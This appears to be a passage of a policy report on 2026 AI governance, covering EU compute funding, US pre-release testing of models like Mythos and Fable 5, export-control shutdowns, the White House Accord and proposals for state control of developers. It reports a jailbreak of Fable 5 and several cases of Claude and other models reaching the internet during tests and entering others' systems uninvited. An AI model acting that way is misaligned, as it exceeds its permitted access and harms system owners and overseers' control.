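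Computing gets more public money. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Companies are supposed to provide much of the investment. Germany and the EU have also paid for JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer that opened in 2025. It runs on roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, so even Europe's public computing depends on an American supplier.

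Other projects use an American model but try to control where it runs. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector, planned for 2026. It would run on a cloud that an SAP subsidiary operates with Microsoft technology. German staff could keep such a service running for a while if relations with the United States broke down, but they would still need OpenAI for new models and Microsoft for software updates.

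### Do the rules protect people or deepen dependence?

The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether they protect people. Italy's decree suggests that the ban on live facial recognition influences how governments write their laws. Hungary's law shows that a government can still pass measures that discourage protest and keep them for more than a year.

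The best evidence comes from older law. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined people's records to look for benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The campaigners who brought the case did not have to prove that the system had wrongly accused anyone. But the convention and data-protection law also applied to the Dutch tax administration while it was pursuing innocent parents, and they did not protect the parents in time.

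The claim that regulation delays adoption also has some support. The EU gave the AI Act's heavy compliance burden as a reason for postponing it. In 2024 Meta denied companies based in the EU access to models that could process images as well as text, saying European regulation was too unpredictable. But Meta mainly complained about data-protection law, so the AI Act was at most part of the reason.

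Europe's shortage of money and computing power explains more of its dependence on American suppliers than the AI Act does. European ministries relied on American software and cloud services long before the Act passed in 2024, and its strictest rules for public authorities have yet to take effect. Britain has no equivalent law, but it also relies on American developers, and OpenAI could still pause its British data-centre project when it chose.

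The rules could still make it harder for agencies to end their dependence on foreign suppliers. The British team behind GOV.UK Chat designed it to switch between models, and a European benefits agency would want to do the same. Under the Act, it would have to test and document its agent with each model, so keeping a second supplier ready would cost more. Much of that work would be sensible anyway, since an agency should not move benefit claims to an untested model in an emergency. But a small agency might decide that it can afford to do this work for only one model, and choose the American model that performs best.

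## Government access to models before release, and the White House Accord

The European Union regulates AI developers by statute, but no American law requires a company to show the federal government a model before selling it. Federal officials still began testing unreleased models during 2026. They also used some of these models and influenced which customers could have them, mostly by asking the companies. Much of this started after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computers.

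### Claude Mythos and its first users

Many serious computer break-ins exploit mistakes in software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, can read code and find such mistakes. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers and defenders can both use that ability, so Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and offered it first to organisations that could repair widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access.

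By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could now find flaws faster than they could check, report and fix them. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some analysts doubted that Mythos was so exceptional, and a report reposted on SoylentNews mentions studies in which cheaper models found flaws about as well. If the analysts were right, keeping Mythos off the market gave defenders less extra time than Anthropic hoped.

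A bank with early access could repair its systems before criminals had similar tools. At this stage, a private company decided which banks got early access and which had to wait.

The government wanted Mythos too, although the Pentagon had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quoted an official who saw progress in Anthropic's talks with the White House but none with the Pentagon. Another official said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to sell Mythos. Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American networks, was already using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which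 was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products were a security threat.

The use described in most detail was defensive. According to the SoylentNews repost, the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own Microsoft software. Nobody has published an account of the agency using it to attack anyone, though an intelligence agency would be unlikely to announce that.

Restricting access did not fully work either. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor. Each additional early user, including a government agency, adds another way for someone to gain unauthorised access.

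### The order of 2 June

On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, test their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar voluntary arrangements under President Biden. CAISI looks for risks such as hacking and other misuse. It can tell a company what it finds but cannot stop a release.

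The White House wanted a more formal arrangement. Under a draft executive order, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of early access. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had each spoken to him in the preceding hours. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted the period cut to 14 days. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

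The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets out a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
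3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in systems such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The threshold also covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

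Companies do not have to take part. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery behind it. TechTarget warns that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

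The NSA is a practical choice because its staff know how the best attackers work, and because developers would find it harder to train a model to pass secret tests. Görgen objects that intelligence officers would do the testing while civilian bodies only helped define which models qualified. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model during early access, but leaves the details to a later agreement with developers. It is therefore unclear whether officials may only test the model or may also use it for other work.

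### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everybody, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

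According to HEAL Security, the department relied on two existing export powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence if a product might end up with a foreign military-intelligence service. The act removes most of the usual grounds for challenging such agency decisions in court, so Anthropic had little choice but to comply and negotiate.

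Anthropic wrote that the letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Still, if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could keep a frontier model on sale, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

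The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking abilities harder to abuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable 5 was due to be available worldwide again the next day.

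The episode shows that the government could already take a model off the market without a new law. This is consistent with the wording of the June order, which rules out creating a licensing system only under its own section. Export law is an awkward tool for this purpose, however, because a developer able to verify that its users were American could have kept selling them a model that officials considered dangerous, while a harmless customer in Denmark lost access. European ministries had also now seen Washington cut off American AI without notice, which until then had been a hypothetical risk.

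### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group at first. This was the first time the American government had asked a company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access and said it planned a general release within weeks.

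Accounts differ on who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also says the government approved the participants.

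Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was legally true, since no published order compelled OpenAI to do anything. But the request came within two weeks of the government forcing its main rival's best products offline, and OpenAI must have considered what might happen if it refused.

A White House official later told CNBC that companies decide the timing and scope of releases and that the administration does not approve or reject them, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the CNBC report. CNBC also reported that officials might gain a decisive say over early users, so that schemes like Project Glasswing would need the government's agreement on who could join. Elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide which hospitals and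 banks get protection first, so this would solve one problem with Glasswing, but it would also let an administration favour its friends.

### The confidential framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing three people who spoke to Axios, reports that the review covers only closed models. The government reportedly examines them in secure environments for 30 days, during which the developers' staff have limited use of them.

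Exempting open-weight models spares small developers and academics a review they lack the resources for. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so only a check before release can keep a dangerous open model out of circulation.

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and an explanation of the framework's legal authority. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the executive is now choosing which companies can release products, though no law lets it do so. Administration officials would answer that they need no special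 authority to make requests that companies are free to refuse.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but wanted to see its standards, structure and procedures. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their market position.

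That distinction is sensible. Publishing the NSA's test questions would help developers cheat and might teach attackers something, but neither risk comes from publishing who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it. By mid-October the government had still not released the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The paper also asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and depends on such sharing.

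### What the Accord requires

The June order covers how well a model can hack on request, but by September the companies also had to explain models that had broken into systems without being asked. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

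On 29 September the leaders of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from entering systems they are not supposed to.
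2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord's structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts. But investors trust financial auditors partly because the law sets accounting standards, licenses auditors and punishes fraud. The Accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that lied to investors about its controls might be sued for the lie, but not for breaking the Accord.

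The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. The companies also choose their own auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

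Even so, the Accord covers a stage of development that the June order does not. A model can cause harm while a company is still training it or using it privately to write code, weeks before offering it to a partner. An internal team can watch that work every day, which no government office currently does. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the Accord "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord says that Congress or regulators might eventually write its measures into law.

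### The weaknesses in cryptography

A disclosure on 5 December tested how these arrangements work when a model finds something that affects almost everybody. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics protecting the internet. Cryptography relies on very hard mathematical problems to secure bank payments, messages and software updates. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

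The US government knew well before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the first private conversations to the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the relevant mathematics | Nothing |
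| 2 December | The NSA told operators of national-security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately | AI companies had reported discoveries to the government |
| 3 December | The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt this research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the agency | Officials wanted to restrict the research |
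| 5 December | The two companies published their joint statement | The weaknesses are real, and each company had found some |

The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They consulted the government closely about disclosure, so officials had a say in what the public learned and when. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, so at least one allied government knew enough to judge it.

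There are good reasons for secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes the details. When the weakness is in the mathematics, there is no single maker to tell, and millions of organisations have to replace their systems. Publishing the method now could help criminals and hostile states before most of those organisations have begun. Anthropic did publish its findings in July, when the stakes were lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which endangered systems in use.

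But a private company cannot tell from the joint statement whether the system protecting its customers' data is affected. Withholding the dates also hides how long the government knew before it warned anyone, which could have been a few days of checking or several months.

The administration had asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. In their statement, the companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running tests. Officials feared that China could steal the work, with reason, since the companies are responsible for their own security. The two sides differ mainly over whether China needs to steal anything. If its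 own models are a few months from the same result, a pause would delay defenders and deny China very little.

### Fixing flaws or keeping them

An intelligence agency that learns of an unknown software flaw can report it, which makes everyone safer, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. It can't do both for long, because the Russian ministry it wants to spy on may run the same software as an American hospital. The US government has a process in which several agencies decide whether to report each flaw. In January 2020, for example, the NSA told Microsoft about a major flaw in Windows 10. The Washington Post called this "a major shift" towards security and away from collecting tools for spying, according to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020).

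Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in older versions of Windows for years before someone stole and published the tool it used. In 2017 criminals and foreign governments used that tool in attacks that disrupted British hospitals, among other things.

The harm an agency does by keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how many flaws there are. The security expert Dan Geer, quoted by OODA Loop, compared fixing one flaw out of six with fixing one out of six thousand. Fixing one of six makes a system noticeably safer, but when there are thousands, an attacker can use another, so an agency that keeps one secret does little extra harm. The early results from Mythos suggest that serious flaws are plentiful. But they also weaken the argument for secrecy, because defenders with such a model no longer have to fix flaws one at a time. If they can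 find and repair most of the flaws in a program, each one that an agency holds back makes up a larger share of the remaining danger. Rivals with similar models are also more likely to find it.

Cryptographic weaknesses are more tempting to keep secret. A flaw in one program gives access to the computers running it, whereas a broken cipher could let an agency read years of intercepted messages it has stored. Replacing a cipher everywhere also takes years, so the advantage would last.

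The NSA's history makes people suspicious of it. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had promoted a deliberately weak random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, as a government standard, which the government withdrew in 2014. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 to stop the standards agency from consulting the NSA to alter cryptographic standards, but the provision did not become law. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), a partisan account, quotes the provision's sponsor, Representative Thomas Massie, who thinks AI will inevitably find the back doors he believes remain.

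The NSA's behaviour in December suggests otherwise. It urged a rapid move to stronger cryptography, which will eventually make its own spying harder, and according to VandeHei it issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected. There is no public evidence that it exploited the weaknesses before then. But outsiders could not easily tell if it had, and the June order does not make it easier. The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates repairs, with the NSA among its advisers. It does not specify whether the NSA may hold back a flaw that a company reports there, or for how long.

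### Voluntary agreements or binding law

The administration prefers cooperation to legislation. The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the government should partner with innovators and "not stifle them". Agreements also adapt faster than statutes. The framework took 60 days to write, whereas the EU spent years on its AI Act and then postponed part of it. Speed matters if the competition is close. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which approached the best American models on independent tests, and Sacks warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead.

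Voluntary access also works only as long as both sides want it to. A company under commercial pressure might give officials three days with a model, or none. A president can drop the system, just as Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked a Biden order that required developers to share information with the government.

An informal system can also be more forceful than it looks. VandeHei reports that the NSA tests unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He says the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime". His account is hard to reconcile with the assurance in July that the government does not approve or reject releases, unless the companies withdrew the models on officials' advice. When a company gives in to a private request, there is no decision for a court to review or for voters to judge.

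Anthropic argued in June, while its models were offline, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

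Stopping a training run is a bigger step than stopping a release. Officials can test the actual model before a release, but before training they have only the developer's plans, results from smaller models and forecasts that may be wrong. They could block a harmless run, or allow one that turns out to be dangerous halfway through. Evaluators inside the company would make the power to stop training more usable because they could watch a model's abilities develop. Unlike release rules, this power also covers the danger that a model does damage before the company offers it to anyone.

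Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* gives some grounds for suspicion, reporting that Anthropic donated $20 million to a political group that wants stricter AI oversight and that its monthly lobbying spending reached $1.1 million by late 2025. Stricter rules could also favor large developers, because start-ups may not be able to afford the compliance lawyers that large developers can.

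A proposal can be good even if it serves the company making it, and the charge of self-interest fits some rules better than others. Making every developer pay for the same audits would hurt small ones most. But duties that began only above a high level of capability would mainly burden Anthropic and its few closest rivals, and the 60-to-90-day wait would hurt the leading company most. Some supporters of binding rules also don't work for a developer. Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump, and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden who now advises Anthropic, have together asked Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims.

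The coalition that wrote to Trump in September used the same phrase, regulatory capture, about the government's confidential framework. The coalition seems to have the better case. Only the government and the largest developers have seen the framework, so small companies can't read it, lobby against it or challenge it in court as they could with a statute.

### Can a government regulate a company it relies on?

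Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are dangerous enough to review. The NSA also uses such models, so it might lose a valuable tool if it judged one too harshly. In April, it needed Mythos enough to use it despite the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off.

Dependence did not stop the government from acting in June. Commerce was willing to interrupt a product with hundreds of millions of users over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. But the directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it may not have interrupted the NSA's work with the earlier Mythos Preview. A better test of whether dependence deters the government would be a fault in a model that its own operations relied on. Officials would then have to disrupt those operations or leave the fault in place, and they could do either without telling anyone.

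The government also relies on developers for information. It learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from two companies. If they had kept quiet, the NSA might have discovered the weaknesses through its own tests, but only if it had access to the same unreleased models and thought to ask the right questions. The classified tests should reduce this dependence if officials can run them on a company's strongest models, including those it does not plan to sell.

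A regulator can also suspend one company's model more readily if the government has other suppliers, though switching would not help with a flaw that all frontier models share, such as their vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers, in turn, want government contracts, and TechTarget's warning about unofficial requirements suggests that officials can use that to get cooperation they have no legal power to demand. Officials could use this pressure to make a developer improve safety, but they could also use it to persuade the developer to remove a safeguard.

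The United States has faced a similar conflict with nuclear power. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and it later both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. Critics argued that it regulated too leniently an industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress split it up, giving safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission that could refuse and revoke licences. No American body has a comparable job for AI. CAISI is a civilian office that mainly does evaluations, but it cannot stop a release. The NSA, which is also a customer, has more influence over what happens to a model.

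## Proposals for the state to own or command the leading AI project

So far, developers have kept control of their models, and governments have had to buy access to them, test them, or use regulation or threats to influence the companies. Some politicians and writers think these measures are too weak for a technology that could become more powerful than any weapon, and want the state to own or command the leading AI project. No democratic government had taken over a frontier developer by December 2026, but American officials had tried, threatened or discussed several milder steps.

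### Helping to guard the laboratory

The mildest proposal is a security partnership. The government would help a developer protect its weights from foreign spies by vetting staff, securing data centres and sharing intelligence about attackers. In return, officials would learn what the company's models can do. The voluntary testing under President Trump's June 2026 order covers only the second part of this exchange. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that the order leaves developers' terms of use in force, but that closer cooperation may make broad bans on military use harder for them to keep.

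A government and a company can do most of this without a new law, and either can withdraw. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would legally require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The maximum fine is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company worth more than $900 billion could easily pay.

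### Shares, board seats and vetoes

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading developers. The companies would give stock to a public wealth fund, and the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Sanders argues that AI was "built on our collective intelligence", meaning the books, code and images that models learn from, and that the government should therefore be able to "block decisions" it thinks are bad for citizens. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership", since all new technology borrows from what came before.

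Smaller stakes have some less likely supporters. Trump said that a plan for companies to give up shares "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Anthropic instead plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund within the company, if its stockholders agree (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Those shares would be worth $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, but so far the plan gives the public no say in how to spend the money.

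The American government already owns stakes in many companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term for shares or rights to buy them. The largest is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion and was worth roughly $41 billion in October. India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites both countries and concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun".

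Government control of a company depends more on the rights attached to its stake than on the stake's size. A government can profit from shares in Intel without telling Intel what to make. The Trump administration has only a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, but that share lets it veto certain decisions. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois mill after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto. A golden share in an AI developer would cost far less than buying half the company, and it might require the government's consent before the developer published its model weights, sold itself to a foreign buyer or withdrew a model from the military.

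Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government would become a referee with a stake in one of the teams (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). If the government had owned half of Anthropic in June, forcing Fable 5 offline would have damaged its own investment, and it might have hesitated. It could also steer contracts towards companies it partly owns. DeHaven notes that Congress did not approve the administration's investment programme. A Senate defence panel now wants limits on the Pentagon's stakes, an oversight board and regular briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

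### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A government can also direct a company without owning any of it. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act contains two powers. Under the first, the government can make a company accept a contract, and it routinely requires companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. The second lets it allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used this power to ration aluminium and copper during that war but have rarely used it since.

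Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act on 24 February 2026. He could have had several demands in mind, and they differ greatly in law.

| Demand | The government's argument | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the military first | The act plainly allows this | None, if the product and terms stay the same |
| Supply the same model without contractual limits | The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary | The limits are part of the service, and nobody can buy it without them |
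| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government demand one |

Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government on contractual limits, though neither side is certain to win. An order to retrain a model would be much harder to defend. Under the existing regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes. Forcing a company to change how its model behaves could also violate the First Amendment if choosing that behaviour is a form of expression, a question the courts have not settled.

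The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One federal magistrate judge refused to order this because Congress had not granted that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. But Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says no administration has used the act to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service (Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026)).

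Even a lawful order to retrain a model would depend on engineers who might do the work badly or resign. A government that held the weights could remove many of the model's refusals itself, since this takes far less computing than building the model. Demanding the weights would therefore be more useful than ordering retraining. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Without that power, officials would have to argue that the act's allocation power covers making a company hand over its most valuable asset.

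Anthropic refused to give in, and Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein had pointed out that a threat can work without reaching court, because a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties. This one failed and drew criticism in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the act to help the administration "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy support for it in both parties.

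Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House bill would extend them to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. The limit would constrain presidents less than it seems to, because they can declare national emergencies themselves. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration was still announcing energy projects under the act in late October. Those projects use the act's spending powers rather than its power to compel.

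### A joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected one in some form by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and that no democracy should leave a chief executive in command of it. He imagined that the companies would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

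In such a project, the companies would contribute models, chips and staff, and the government would contribute money, sites, electricity and protection. Congress would have to fund it, and the partners would have to agree on who owned the result. Ownership could be awkward to settle, since under the Genesis Mission's sample contracts a laboratory can own improvements to a model that it has no right to run. Rivals that pooled their research could also break competition law, but the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under an approved voluntary agreement.

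The research group Forethought would prefer several democracies to share control. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests giving each member a fixed share of the votes, with small countries getting less than the United States. Fixed shares would stop a member from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set period, as the first agreement on the Intelsat satellite network did, so that the members could design something better with AGI's help. Countries outside the project would get a share of the benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. The United States would have to give up control of something its own companies had built, which is hard to imagine unless it needed its allies' chips, money or cooperation.

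### Nationalisation, Congress and compensation

Full nationalisation has fewer advocates. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" should not control it. The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counters that every big change in communications technology has brought calls for central control, always on the grounds that the new technology is too powerful to leave alone.

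An American president probably could not nationalise a developer by decree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. A president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or from Congress, and Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met the conditions of the statutes allowing some seizures. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected such a seizure power in 1947.

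Congress then let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse, so a president now has less legal authority to rely on than Truman did. A 1948 conscription law still lets the government take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits artillery shells better than a language model. A court might still defer to a president in a real emergency, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it weighed Anthropic's losses against an active military conflict. Even a ruling against the president might come too late to undo a seizure. Truman could return the steel mills, but once officials had copied a model's weights, the company could never be sure they had deleted every copy.

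A government can take command of a company quickly by passing a law. In April 2025 the British Parliament met on a Saturday and in one day passed a law that let ministers direct British Steel's operations, while its Chinese owner kept the shares. A similar law for AI would give Britain less control, because although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its parent company, Google, is American and can store the weights and run the models abroad.

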